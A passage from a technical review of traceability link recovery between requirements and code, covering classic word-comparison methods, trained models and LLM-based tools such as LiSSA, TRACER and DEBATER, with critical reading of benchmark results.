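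Exposure is quite likely, because the version of Dronology that Banerjee and colleagues used is in a public GitHub repository, and eTour and iTrust have been available for download for years. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study that found significant overlap between another benchmark, the Java bug collection Defects4J, and The Stack, a large set of GitHub code used for training. This kind of check requires access to the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can do it for GPT-5. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which looked for leaks in 83 software engineering benchmarks, used the model StarCoder partly because its training data is public.

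GPT-5 clearly had not memorized the answers well enough to repeat them, since it missed 139 of eTour's 308 links in the example above, and at most 60 of those involved files it was not given. Familiarity with the code could still have helped it find the other links.

One way to avoid contamination is to test models on projects newer than their training data. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) introduces two datasets built from projects created after May 1, 2024, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. The best model had F1 scores of 79.4% and 80.4%. These are far higher than typical scores on eTour or iTrust, but they don't show that contamination is harmless, because the task was easier in at least one way. User guides and API references often name the code they describe. The training data of newer models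 may also include these datasets.

### No benchmark for agent-written code

There appears to be no benchmark that combines agent-written code with human-made reference links. A few recent studies come close:

- *TraceDev* has agents write new code from the eTour and SMOS use cases, but it scores the quality of the code and not the accuracy of links.
- *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* covers 840 programs written by models, some with a requirement identifier on nearly every line. It tests whether a checker catches planted identifiers that don't exist. A real identifier on the wrong line would pass.
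- Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoTrace*, studied agents that changed the same code over many rounds, using tests to decide whether each round succeeded. In failed rounds after the first, 55% of the source-file changes were outside the files that a human-written solution changed. This suggests that agents often work on the wrong files, though a file missing from one human solution isn't necessarily wrong.

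Results from older, human-written systems could overstate or understate how well a tool traces agent-written code. Agents tend to name things consistently and write many comments, which should help a tool that reads the code. But a comment may repeat the requirement above code that does something else, and a tool could then wrongly link that code to the requirement. Agent-written code may also be distributed differently across files. *TraceDev* produced more than 12 files per eTour use case, while the benchmark links each use case to about five files on average.

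A team can get a better estimate by making a small reference set from its own code. Two people could independently link the same 20 requirements to code and then settle their disagreements, which would also show how far they agree on what a link is. To measure recall, they have to search the whole code base for each requirement, because checking only the tool's proposals would not reveal the links it missed. If this gives 100 reference links and the tool finds 80, its estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good tool from a poor one. The margin is wider if a few broad requirements account for most of the links.

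## Recovering links by comparing the words of requirements and code

The first tools for trace link recovery compared the words in a requirement with the words in each code file and proposed the closest matches. These tools take little compute and need no example links. Many current tools still begin with a version of this comparison, and their later steps usually don't recover files that it excludes.

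Antoniol, Canfora and three co-authors introduced this method in a 2002 paper. It assumes that programmers give functions, variables and classes meaningful names, as Antoniol, Canfora and De Lucia (2025) explain in their retrospective, *Recovering Traceability Links Between Code and Documentation*. Mahmoud and Niu (2015) identify another assumption, that a project uses consistent terminology across its requirements and code. When the two use different words for the same thing, researchers call this vocabulary mismatch.

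### The vector space model

The original method, the vector space model, has four steps:

1. **Split the text into words.** The tool breaks an identifier such as userName into "user" and "name", converts everything to lowercase and drops very common words such as "the". It usually also reduces words to a stem, so that "logins" becomes "login".
2. **Weight each word.** The usual weight is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

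$$w = tf \times \ln\left(\frac{N}{df}\right)$$

Here $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of files in the project, and $df$ is the number of files that contain the word. A rare word gets a high weight, and a word that occurs in every file gets a weight of zero.

3. **Measure similarity.** Each text is now a vector, meaning a list of weights with one position for every word in the project. The tool computes the cosine of the angle between the requirement's vector $r$ and the file's vector $f$:

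$$\cos(r, f) = \frac{\sum_i r_i f_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words with nonzero weight.

4. **Rank and cut off.** The tool sorts the files by score and keeps those above a threshold, or a fixed number from the top. Each remaining pair is a candidate link, which a tool has proposed and nobody has yet confirmed.

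In a constructed example, the requirement is "Lock a user's account after five failed logins", and the project has three files. AttemptGuard counts failed logins and refuses further attempts, so the requirement should link to it. AccountPage displays a user's account with a padlock icon, and LoginForm draws the login box.

| File | Words after splitting | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AccountPage | account (twice), page, show, user, name, lock, icon | 0.61 |
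| LoginForm | login (twice), form, button, user, name | 0.47 |
| AttemptGuard | attempt (twice), guard, limit, user, id, deny, access | 0.00 |

"Lock", "account" and "login" each occur in one file, so each occurrence has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.10. The calculation leaves out "five" and "failed" because they occur in no file and can't affect the ranking. AccountPage shares "lock" and "account" with the requirement and ranks first. AttemptGuard shares only "user", which has no weight because it occurs in all three files.

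No threshold would help here. A threshold of 0.5 keeps one wrong file, and 0.4 keeps two. To propose AttemptGuard, the tool would have to propose every file in the project.

Adding the comment "Lock account after five failed logins" to AttemptGuard would raise its score to 0.46 and lower the other two below 0.15, partly because "lock", "account" and "login" would no longer be unique to one file. AttemptGuard would get the same score even if the code under the comment locked the account after fifty failures or never locked it at all.

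### Latent semantic indexing

Latent semantic indexing (LSI) was meant to reduce vocabulary mismatch by using the words around each word. It starts from a table $A$ with a row for each word and a column for each file, filled with weights such as TF-IDF. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, rewrites the table as $A = U \Sigma V^T$. This is a sum of patterns of words that occur together, ordered by how much of the table each pattern accounts for. The tool keeps only the $k$ strongest patterns.

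Each file then has $k$ numbers, often a few hundred, instead of thousands of word weights. Words that tend to occur in the same files get similar numbers, even if they never occur next to each other. The tool converts the requirement in the same way and computes the cosine as before.

If the constructed project had more files, and several of them used both "login" and "attempt", LSI could treat the two words as related, and AttemptGuard would score above zero. With only the original three files, it would still score zero, because no weighted word connects it to either of the other files. LSI can find word associations only in the project's own text, and a small project may not have enough text to show them.

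### The founding experiments

*Linking E-Mails and Source Code Artifacts* (Bacchelli, Lanza and Robbes, 2010) summarizes the early tests. In a 2002 paper, Antoniol and colleagues compared the vector space model with a probabilistic model, which estimates how likely a document is to relate to a given class. They used two systems. They linked LEDA, a C++ library with 208 classes and about 95,000 lines of code, to 88 pages of its manual, with 98 true links. In a student project, they matched 60 classes to functional requirements written beforehand, with 58 true links. The vector space model did better overall on both systems.

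LEDA was an unusually easy test. Scripts had generated its manual pages from comments in the source files, so the pages contained the same function, parameter and data type names as the code. Few requirements resemble their code that closely. The student project was a fairer test of linking requirements to code, but it was very small.

Marcus and Maletic tried LSI on the same two systems in 2003 and got slightly better results, especially on LEDA. This is weaker evidence for LSI than it appears, because they also kept the comments in the code, which Antoniol and colleagues had ignored. On LEDA, that meant comparing manual pages with the comments they came from.

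Hayes, Dekhtyar and Sundaram (2006) linked requirements to other requirements, not to code. One system they studied had about 20,000 lines of C and 455 documents, and the other had 58 documents. They tested the vector space model, the same model with a simple thesaurus, and LSI. A thesaurus addresses vocabulary mismatch directly because a person can enter "failed login" and "attempt" as related terms, but has to think of the pair first. Hayes and colleagues argued that such tools should give analysts a list of candidate links and leave the decision to them.

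Bacchelli and colleagues criticize all these studies for using only a few small systems with few documents. Their own experiment shows that a shared name can be weak evidence of a link. They sampled developers' e-mails from six open-source projects, identified by hand which classes or functions each e-mail discussed, then searched the e-mails for exact class and function names. In five projects, the search found 68% to 74% of the true links, but only 9% to 32% of its matches were correct. In the sixth, both figures were about 40%. Many of the false matches probably came from code named with ordinary words, which people also use when they aren't discussing the code.

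A more recent comparison is a better guide to how the classic methods perform on requirements and code. Hey and Frattini ran both on eTour and iTrust:

| Method | eTour precision | eTour recall | iTrust precision | iTrust recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector space model | 55.7% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| LSI | 45.2% | 45.3% | 25.1% | 25.5% |

These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the reference links to pick the best cut-off for each project. A team without reference links would have to guess the cut-off and would usually do worse. LSI was a little better on iTrust and about level on eTour, where it found slightly more links but made more false proposals, so it did little to fix the mismatch. By 2017, one group of researchers writing in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, said that the various word-comparison methods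 performed comparably. The editors acknowledged that industry had not adopted the research community's tools.

### Models trained on confirmed links

The next generation of tools learned from pairs of requirements and code that people had already judged as linked or unlinked. Training adjusted the model until its outputs matched those judgments. A model trained this way can learn that "login" and "attempt" go together even though the words look nothing alike.

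Guo, Cheng and Cleland-Huang (2017) used a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Word order can therefore affect the result, whereas the vector space model treats "the user locks the account" and "the account locks the user" as the same text. After reading both texts, the network compares their lists and estimates whether there is a link. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits the study with showing that such networks could learn useful representations of software documents. But these networks usually start with no knowledge of language, so they need a lot of labeled data.

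Lin and colleagues' T-BERT (2021) reduced that need. It takes BERT, a language model that has learned general patterns from a large amount of unlabeled text, and trains it further on known links. Zhang and colleagues credit this work with showing that a simple design far outperformed earlier methods. The design joins the two texts into a single input, so the model can relate any word in one to any word in the other. However, the model has to process every pair separately, which for iTrust would mean 29,606 runs.

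Guo and colleagues linked requirements to design descriptions for train control systems, and Lin and colleagues linked issues to commits. Neither task is quite the same as linking requirements to code.

Even with BERT, a team needs some confirmed links from its own project to train the model. Hey and Frattini observe that this is true of all recent learning approaches except those that prompt a large language model. But a team usually turns to link recovery because it doesn't have links, and a new project that an agent wrote last month may have none, so someone would first have to link part of the system by hand.

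Zhang and colleagues used a small number of confirmed links to generate more training data. For each confirmed pair, they had a large language model write new code from the requirement and a new requirement from the code. A project with 150 confirmed links would have 450 training pairs. In tests on four public datasets, the extra pairs improved an existing trained model by up to 26.66%. Replacing its encoder (the part that turns text into numbers) with one that could handle longer texts added another 2.21% to 11.25%. The wording of the prompts mattered much more than which leading language model they used.

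The 26.66% gain is the best case, so a typical gain would be smaller. The approach could still suit agent-written code, because a third of the enlarged training set is code that a model wrote from a requirement, much as a coding agent does. A tool trained on such pairs might do better on an agent's code than older benchmarks suggest. It might also learn to rely on the requirement's words reappearing in the code, which would make it more vulnerable to misleading comments.

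### Why linking issues to commits is easier

Some of the highest published scores in this field are for linking issues to commits. *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 of about 0.95 for the leading method on that task. For linking requirements to code, the leading trained method averaged about 0.70.

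The main difference between a commit and a code file is that a commit comes with a message in ordinary language. If an issue is titled "Login page crashes on empty password", the message might be "Fix crash when password is empty", and a tool can match the two without looking at the code. Code files consist largely of keywords and calls to other code, which may have little to do with what the requirement describes.

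Zou and colleagues give an example from iTrust. Use case UC3 describes how users log in. Its reference links include EmailUtil.java, a file that sends e-mail, but the use case mentions e-mail only once, as a minor step in a subflow. The file also contains many database calls, which have no counterpart in the use case. A person who knew the system could explain the link, but the wording gives little evidence for it.

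To measure this problem across projects, they first calculated how many distinct words a pair of texts share, as a fraction of all the distinct words in either. They then compared the average for linked pairs with the average for unlinked pairs:

$$\text{Difference ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{true}} - P_{\text{false}}}{P_{\text{false}}}$$

To measure how well shared words distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones, subtract the average overlap of unlinked pairs from that of linked pairs, then divide by the unlinked average. If linked pairs share 12% of their words on average and unlinked pairs share 8%, the ratio is 0.5. If the averages are equal, the ratio is zero and the number of shared words doesn't help identify which pairs are linked. A study that applied this measure to 99 projects from 50 papers concluded that text similarity alone works poorly when one side is code. A team could calculate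 the ratio for its own project from a few dozen hand-checked links before it pays for a tool.

A vendor who advertises 95% accuracy in tracing may have measured links between issues and commits. That result would be valid, but only for matching issues to the text of commit messages. An agent that has just read an issue will tend to repeat its wording in the commit message, so these links should be easy to recover for agent-written code. However, they show only which issue the agent was working on.

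### What current tools keep

Current tools have mostly replaced word counts with embeddings. An embedding is also a list of numbers representing a text, but it is produced by a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool still ranks files by cosine and keeps the top ones. Embeddings improve on LSI because the associations between words come from outside the project. "Login" and "attempt" appear together many times in an embedding model's training text, so the model could give AttemptGuard a reasonable score even in the three-file example.

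Hey and Frattini tested embedding retrieval on its own, using an OpenAI embedding model and keeping 20 files per requirement. It found 81.5% of the reference links on eTour with a precision of 21.6%, and 53.1% on iTrust with a precision of 5.8%. Precision was low mostly because the tool always kept 20 files. For eTour's 58 use cases, it proposed 1,160 pairs, but only 308 pairs are true links, so even perfect retrieval would have had a precision of 26.6%. The maximum on iTrust is 10.9%.

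Recall matters more at this stage because the tool usually passes the retrieved files to a language model for the final decision, and later steps cannot recover links that retrieval missed. On eTour, retrieval reduced the pairs to examine by 83% but lost 57 true links. On iTrust, it lost 134 of 286 true links.

The vector space model's recall on eTour was only 42.7%. The researchers set its cut-off to balance precision and recall, so it proposed far fewer pairs, and the low recall doesn't show that embeddings rank files better. A fair comparison would keep 20 files for both methods.

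Many tools also use the structure of the code as evidence. If LoginForm calls AttemptGuard, and LoginForm has a fairly high score for the requirement about locking accounts, the tool can raise AttemptGuard's score for that requirement too. This can find the right file even when its words don't match the requirement's. It can also produce false links, because a logging or database class that much of the program calls would get a higher score for many unrelated requirements.

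The evidence that code structure helps is mixed. The tool FTLR compares single sentences of a requirement with single methods in the code, and also uses calls between methods. In Hey and Frattini's tests it found 59.7% of eTour's links with 50.5% precision, clearly better than the two classic methods, but on iTrust it was no better than LSI. FTLR differs from both methods in several ways, so the gain on eTour can't be credited to structure alone. Zou and colleagues added several kinds of evidence to a trained network, including code dependencies, user feedback and finer-grained text comparison. Across twelve projects, its average F1 was 3.68% better than the previous leading method's. That method already used dependencies between files, so this modest gain came from adding more evidence.

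### How the wording of requirements affects recovery

A team can change how it writes requirements more easily than how a tool works, and Hey and Frattini's study of supposed quality defects offers some guidance. The researchers took 28 defects from a published catalog, labeling 13 by hand and 15 with software. Twelve were too rare or too unevenly spread to analyze. They estimated how each of the remaining 16 affected precision, recall, F1 and F2 for five tools: the two classic methods, FTLR, embedding retrieval, and LiSSA, which adds a language model to that retrieval.

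| Feature of the requirement | Effect on recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Its code files also implement many other requirements ("scattered") | Lowers all four measures |
| A long step | Lowers precision |
| Pronouns that refer back to earlier text | Lower precision and recall |
| Negatives, such as "shall not" | Lower precision and recall |
| Sentences that don't start with a noun phrase | Lower the tools' scores |
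| Implementation detail | Slightly raises recall and F2 |
| Alternative steps mixed into the main sequence | Raise recall and F2 |
| Complex sentences | Raise precision, at a small cost in recall |
| Links to many code files ("tangled") | Raises precision |

eTour's feedback use case has examples of two of these. The step "Activate the feature on the issue of feedback" starts with a verb and doesn't say who acts. The step that adds the site to the list of visited sites contains implementation detail.

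The study reports that 13 of the 16 features had at least a weak effect on at least one measure, but chance alone could produce a number close to that. An effect counted as weak if its 50% credible interval, the range estimated to have an even chance of containing the true value, did not include zero. A feature with no effect would pass that test about half the time, and each feature had four chances, one for each measure. The results that Hey and Frattini describe as significant are stronger. Among these, scattered requirements worsened every measure, and long steps, pronouns and negatives worsened precision. The benefit of implementation detail to F2 was not significant, although the effect was in the same direction for all five tools.

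The largest quantified effect is for tangled requirements. Precision was about 20 percentage points higher for use cases with 12 linked files, the most in the sample, than for those with the fewest. But the researchers measured tangling by counting reference links, so part of the effect is arithmetic. A tool that always proposes 20 files can reach at most 60% precision on a requirement with 12 true links, and only 5% on a requirement with one. As expected from this, embedding retrieval gained the most from tangling, while FTLR and LiSSA stayed fairly stable and the two classic methods did worse. These results are not a reason to combine requirements to get better links.

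Use cases with many steps also affected the tools differently. The vector space model improved, probably because more text means more chances to share a word with the code. LSI, FTLR and embedding retrieval got slightly worse, and LiSSA didn't change much. A team with long use cases therefore has some reason to prefer a tool with a language model in it. However, the evidence comes from only two old systems, and the study was observational, so it didn't compare different versions of the same requirement.

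Naming the actor at the start of each sentence, repeating a noun instead of using "it", and keeping steps short have no downside, and they also make a requirement easier for people to read. Negatives are harder to avoid because many important requirements are prohibitions, but writers can sometimes rephrase them. For example, "a tourist must not leave feedback twice" could become "the system accepts one feedback entry per tourist for each site", which is more precise and shares more words with code that would implement it.

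Hey and Frattini cite evidence that implementation detail in requirements leads teams to commit to design decisions too early and then redo work. That is a serious drawback for a small and uncertain gain in recall. Putting a requirement identifier in the code gives the requirement and the code a word in common without dictating the design.

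## Recovering links with large language models

Embedding retrieval is better at discarding files than at choosing them. On eTour, nearly four in five files it keeps are incorrect matches. A large language model can read a requirement and a file together and work out whether the file implements the requirement, even if they share few words, so many recent tools leave the final decision to one. These tools differ mainly in how much code the model receives and whether anything checks its answers.

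### Retrieval followed by a yes-or-no question

LiSSA, the tool that Fuchß and colleagues built, is the one that later work usually tries to beat. It works in three steps:

1. For each requirement, LiSSA uses embedding retrieval to keep the top 20 files.
2. LiSSA sends a language model the requirement and one of the 20 files. It asks whether there is a traceability link between them and tells the model to give its reasoning and then answer yes or no. It repeats this for the other 19 files.
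3. Every "yes" becomes a candidate link. LiSSA throws the reasoning away.

For iTrust this takes 2,620 questions, where asking about every possible pair would take 29,606.

Fuchß and colleagues also tried splitting requirements into sentences and code into methods. They linked a requirement to a file if any of its sentences matched any of the file's methods. On eTour this cut F1 from 52.6% to 17.2%, partly because a single wrong match is enough to create a false link. Splitting helped on SMOS but not on average.

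LiSSA outperformed earlier tools on average when it used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Fuchß and colleagues still judged that it wasn't good enough for practical use, even if a person checks every link.

### Where the true links get lost

Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt LiSSA with GPT-5, in the version from August 2025, and ran it on eTour, iTrust and the smaller version of Dronology. Their counts show how many true links each stage lost:

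| Benchmark | Reference links | Retrieval recall | Lost in retrieval | Rejected by GPT-5 | Found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eTour | 308 | 80.5% | 60 | 79 | 169 |
| iTrust | 286 | 53.1% | 134 | 15 | 137 |
| Dronology | 393 | 44.8% | 217 | 81 | 95 |

GPT-5 never receives files outside the top 20, so LiSSA's recall cannot exceed retrieval recall, which averages 59.5% over the three benchmarks.

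Banerjee and colleagues call retrieval the main bottleneck, which is right for iTrust and Dronology, but on eTour GPT-5 rejected more true links than retrieval lost. Part of the loss on Dronology comes from the cap on how many files the tool keeps for each requirement. RE77, the broad requirement about waypoints, has 76 linked files, so a tool that keeps 20 must lose at least 56 of them. Keeping more files would allow more true links to be recovered, but the model would have to answer more questions and could wrongly answer "yes" more often.

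A newer language model did not reliably improve the results. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, precision on eTour rose from 40.9% to 53.8%, but recall fell from 73.4% to 54.9%, and F2 fell by almost nine points. GPT-5 answered "yes" less often. On iTrust, both precision and recall improved.

LiSSA's other weakness is that the model judges each file alone. Suppose a screen must show a patient's name, but the record it reads contains only an ID number, so another class has to look up the name. Nothing in that class mentions the screen, so a model that reads only the requirement and that class has little evidence that the two are linked.

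### Giving the model the whole codebase

TRACER is the simplest of three tools that Banerjee and colleagues propose. For each requirement, it sends GPT-5 the requirement and every code file in a single request, without retrieval, and GPT-5 returns a list of linked files.

This is possible because models can now take much longer inputs. Alor and colleagues put the limits of leading models in 2025 at 128,000 to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). eTour and iTrust are small enough to fit, but a team whose system has millions of lines would still need retrieval or another way to narrow down the files. Reading everything also costs more. TRACER sends about six times as many files per requirement as LiSSA on eTour, and about eleven times as many on iTrust.

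The extra reading helps with UC53, the eTour use case in which a tourist leaves feedback. Retrieval-based tools find two of its six linked files, IDBVisitBC and DBVisitPR. TRACER also finds IDBVisitPR, an interface with a method for inserting feedback, and CulturalHeritageVisitChecker, which validates what the tourist entered. It misses SiteTableModel, which has none of the use case's vocabulary, and ControlData, in which only 30 of 281 lines check visits.

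TRACER also proposes four files that are not in the reference set: TouristClientManager, BeanVisitBC, BeanVisitPR and DBVisitBC. Against that set, its precision on this use case is 50% and its recall is 67%, but the set may wrongly omit DBVisitBC.

The paper's explanations of this result are hard to reconcile. It attributes the misses of retrieval-based tools to a large gap in terminology, but attributes TRACER's success on two of the same files to names and comments that closely match the use case. If the wording does match, retrieval may have kept those two files and GPT-5 may have rejected them when it judged each one alone. The published example doesn't show whether retrieval or GPT-5 excluded them.

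### How much the prompt matters

Banerjee and colleagues used two prompts. The cautious prompt asks whether there is a traceability link and requests reasoning and a list of files. Despite its name, it contains no instruction to be careful. The inclusive prompt adds one sentence: "Maximize recall with traceability links, prefer false positives over false negatives."

The table below gives the averages over the three benchmarks, including those for CORRECTOR and DEBATER, which add agents to check the links. The counts are totals over the benchmarks, which together contain 987 reference links.

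| Tool | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 | Links proposed | True links found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 961 | 401 |
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | Inclusive | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | Not given | Not given |
| TRACER | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% | 1,173 | 473 |
| TRACER | Inclusive | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% | 4,759 | 788 |
| CORRECTOR | Inclusive | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% | 2,655 | 640 |
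| DEBATER | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 1,741 | 571 |
| DEBATER | Inclusive | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 3,062 | 682 |

(One sentence in the paper attaches DEBATER's two F2 scores to the wrong prompts. The figures here follow its tables.)

The paper's main result is that TRACER with the inclusive prompt raises recall by 38.6 points over LiSSA with the cautious prompt. The inclusive prompt alone raises LiSSA's recall by about 13 points, so only about 26 points come from reading the whole codebase. Reading the whole codebase also lowers precision by 12 points, and the two tools end up with almost the same F2.

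With the cautious prompt, the case for reading everything is clearer, though the gain is smaller. TRACER's recall is eight points higher than LiSSA's at the same precision. The gain is 16 points on iTrust but less than two on Dronology, where GPT-5 found only a quarter of the links even with every file available. For RE77, the inclusive prompt produced 28 true links instead of two, along with 25 false ones.

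Other work confirms that small changes in a prompt's wording matter. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested prompts that ask whether a design element fulfills a requirement. With GPT-4o mini, changing "fulfill" to "directly fulfill" raised precision from 38% to 49% without reducing recall. But a small Llama model given a prompt containing "directly" rejected nearly every pair, and its F2 was 7%. A prompt written for that model raised its F2 to 40%.

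Fuchß and colleagues suspect that terms such as "related" and "traceability link" are too vague for a model to apply consistently. A team could instead define a link in the prompt, for example by saying that a file is linked to a requirement if someone would have to change the file when the requirement changes. Anyone judging recovered links needs the exact prompt and model version, since adding one sentence to the prompt raised TRACER's average recall from 50% to 81%.

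### Adding a critic or a debate

TRACER never checks its own answer. CORRECTOR and DEBATER both add further agents that do, and all of the agents use GPT-5.

CORRECTOR starts with the same request that TRACER uses with the inclusive prompt. A critic agent then looks for false links in the resulting list, but is not allowed to add files. Finally, an author agent receives the list, the relevant code and the critic's objections, and decides which links to keep.

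DEBATER starts with two agents that both receive the whole codebase. The first lists the files it considers linked to the requirement, and the second lists the files it considers unlinked, each with reasons. They then exchange lists. The first agent looks for files that the second wrongly excluded, and the second looks for files that the first wrongly included. After this single exchange, a judge agent reads the arguments and makes the final list.

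CORRECTOR proposed 1,956 fewer false links than TRACER did with the inclusive prompt, but it also found 148 fewer true ones, so it avoided about 13 false links for each true link lost. DEBATER avoided 15. Both are worthwhile trade-offs for a team that has to pay people to check the links.

With the cautious prompt, debate had the opposite effect. DEBATER found 98 more true links than TRACER but also proposed 470 more false ones. So debate makes the outcome depend less on the prompt, because recall differs between the two prompts by 30 points for TRACER and only 11 for DEBATER.

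UC26S2, an iTrust use case, shows how debate can add links. A health worker views a lab procedure along with the names of the patient and the technician. The reference set links this use case to six files. The procedure's record contains only ID numbers, so the program must fetch both names from elsewhere.

With the cautious prompt, TRACER found only the file whose documentation restates the use case. DEBATER found that file and two more, including AuthDAO, which is documented as handling authentication but has a method that turns an ID into a name. With the inclusive prompt, DEBATER also found PatientDAO, which looks up patients' names, but its list grew from eight files to sixteen.

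Links such as the one to AuthDAO help estimate the effect of a change, because changing name lookup could break the lab procedure screen. But they are poor evidence of why AuthDAO exists, since many other features probably need to look up names too.

Banerjee and colleagues examined 55 iTrust use cases in this way. In 12 of them, DEBATER with the cautious prompt found true links that TRACER had missed. This doesn't prove that the arguing helped, because DEBATER also runs the model several times for each requirement. The study lacks a fair control, which would run TRACER equally often and combine its answers.

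The judge's instructions also contain the agents' arguments but not the code. If one agent describes a file wrongly and its opponent doesn't object, the judge can't detect the error.

### Choosing among the tools

DEBATER with the cautious prompt has the highest average F2, but a different configuration wins on each benchmark:

- On eTour, DEBATER with the cautious prompt scores 64.2%. The original LiSSA with GPT-4o is less than a point behind, at 63.3%.
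- On iTrust, TRACER with the cautious prompt scores 52.5%, and DEBATER scores 52.3%.
- On Dronology, TRACER with the inclusive prompt scores 44.6%, well ahead of DEBATER with the cautious prompt at 35.9%.

The paper gives one result per configuration, with the caveat that repeated runs could differ slightly. The evidence is too weak to show which tool is best for an unfamiliar project.

The quality of a project's requirements and code gives some indication of which method will suit it. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the requirements limits retrieval, while the quality of the code limits a model that reads everything. Results on iTrust support this. Its use cases omit who is acting and depend on one another for meaning, but 216 of its 226 classes have descriptive comments. With the cautious prompt, TRACER's gain over LiSSA was largest on this project. In eTour, a class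 called Tourist only displays a form, and misleading names like that can lead the model to the wrong file.

TRACER also considers one requirement at a time, so it can miss links when a feature is spread over several requirements. iTrust's UC6S1 requires a list to show whether a health worker is the patient's designated one, while UC6S2 describes how a patient designates someone. When TRACER traced UC6S1, it missed PatientDAO, the file that handles designation. Banerjee and colleagues found this kind of scattering in 97 of the 105 use cases they inspected. Sending neighboring requirements along with the one being traced would be an obvious remedy, but the study did not test it.

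The choice also depends on how much time a team can spend checking links. At two minutes per link, checking iTrust would take about 15 hours with LiSSA, 30 with cautious DEBATER, 50 with inclusive DEBATER and 71 with inclusive TRACER, which is a lot of work for such a small program.

The extra checking also yields fewer true links per added proposal as the list grows. Going from cautious TRACER to cautious DEBATER adds 568 proposals over the three benchmarks, with a net gain of about one true link for every six added. Going from inclusive DEBATER to inclusive TRACER adds 1,697, with a net gain of one for every 16. That is still far better than searching the pairs that inclusive DEBATER left out, where only about one in 143 is a true link.

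Unchecked links from any of these tools would hide unrequested code by tying it to requirements it doesn't implement. On eTour, inclusive TRACER produced 872 false links for 116 files, an average of more than seven per file. Even LiSSA with the cautious prompt averaged more than one false link per file.

### Why higher scores elsewhere do not carry over

Several recent papers report scores far above those of TRACER and DEBATER, but most of these papers link other kinds of documents or use different versions of the data.

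Alturayeif and colleagues report F2 scores between 68% and 83%, but their datasets link requirements or use cases to design elements, test cases, interaction diagrams and regulations, not to code. Their prompt names the domain, the two kinds of document and the relationship to look for, then gives the model one example of a linked pair and one of an unlinked pair. The examples raised F2 on three datasets and lowered it on the fourth. The test sets were small. The final test used 40% of each dataset, which left about 18 true links in one and about 10 in another, so a single link can change recall by up to 10 points.

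Alor and colleagues linked passages of documentation to code, with best F1 scores close to 80%. From 128 repositories, they picked the two that best met their criteria for detailed, high-quality documentation. They also dropped every passage that had no link to code. A real manual has many such passages, and a model could wrongly link any of them. The model chose among only 29 code items in one project and 76 in the other, whereas TRACER chooses among 116 to 226 files.

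Unlike the others, this study measured whether the model's explanation of a link was right. Another language model graded the explanations, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Depending on the model and the project, between 42.9% and 71.1% of the explanations were fully correct, and more than 97% were at least partly correct. So a correct link often comes with an explanation that is partly wrong, which matters if someone plans to show the explanation to an auditor.

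*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) links requirements to code and reports an F1 of 73.0% on iTrust. A language model breaks each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and breaks each piece of code into similar parts. The model then scores how well the corresponding parts match. Next, it writes an explanation of the link and rates how consistent the explanation is with the requirement. R2Code uses this rating to raise or lower the score.

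Three things make the 73.0% hard to interpret:

- The data are different. Their iTrust has 335 requirements, 1,818 pieces of code and 1,156 reference links. The version that Fuchß and Banerjee used has 131, 226 and 286.
- Simple methods also do unusually well on it. The vector space model has an F1 of 59.3%, compared with 21.7% in Fuchß and colleagues' tests, even though they used the reference links to choose its best cut-off.
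- The paper's figures conflict. Its cost table credits R2Code with 1,156 correct links, which is every link in the reference set, but a recall of 70.5% would give about 815. At that number, each correct link would cost about 35 cents and not the reported 25.

R2Code's self-check is also weaker than it sounds. The rating step receives the requirement and the explanation but not the code, so an explanation that misdescribes the code can pass. When Wang and colleagues removed the check, precision rose from 75.6% to 78.7% and recall fell from 70.5% to 60.8%. If the check had mainly filtered out false links, removing it would have lowered precision and raised recall.

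A fairer comparison between studies is how far each tool beats a simple method on the same data. The simple method below is the vector space model, except for Alor and colleagues, where it is the best of their three baselines. The LiSSA rows use the GPT-5 version with the cautious prompt.

| Source of the score | What it links | Score | Simple method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alor and colleagues, first project | Documentation and code | F1 79.4% | 54.2% |
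| Alor and colleagues, second project | Documentation and code | F1 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Use cases and test cases | F2 83% | 66% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Use cases and interaction diagrams | F2 82% | 63% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Requirements and design elements | F2 68% | 52% |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Requirements and regulations | F2 69% | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues, their iTrust | Requirements and code | F1 73.0% | 59.3% |
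| LiSSA, eTour | Requirements and code | F1 54.3% | 48.3% |
| LiSSA, iTrust | Requirements and code | F1 37.6% | 21.7% |

In every row except regulations, the language model tools lead by 6 to 25 points. LiSSA's lead on iTrust is about as large as the lead on use cases and test cases, although its score is less than half as high. Much of the difference between the published scores therefore comes from the data. A vendor's score means little without a simple method's score on the same data, and the simple method's score is easy to produce.

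### Writing the requirements from the code

*UserTrace* starts from the code instead of existing requirements. It maps which files depend on which, has an agent describe what each piece of code does, and groups related files. Another agent then writes a requirement for each group from the user's point of view. For example, given functions that register users and check passwords, it might write the requirement that users can log in securely. Because each requirement is based on particular files, the same process also produces the links.

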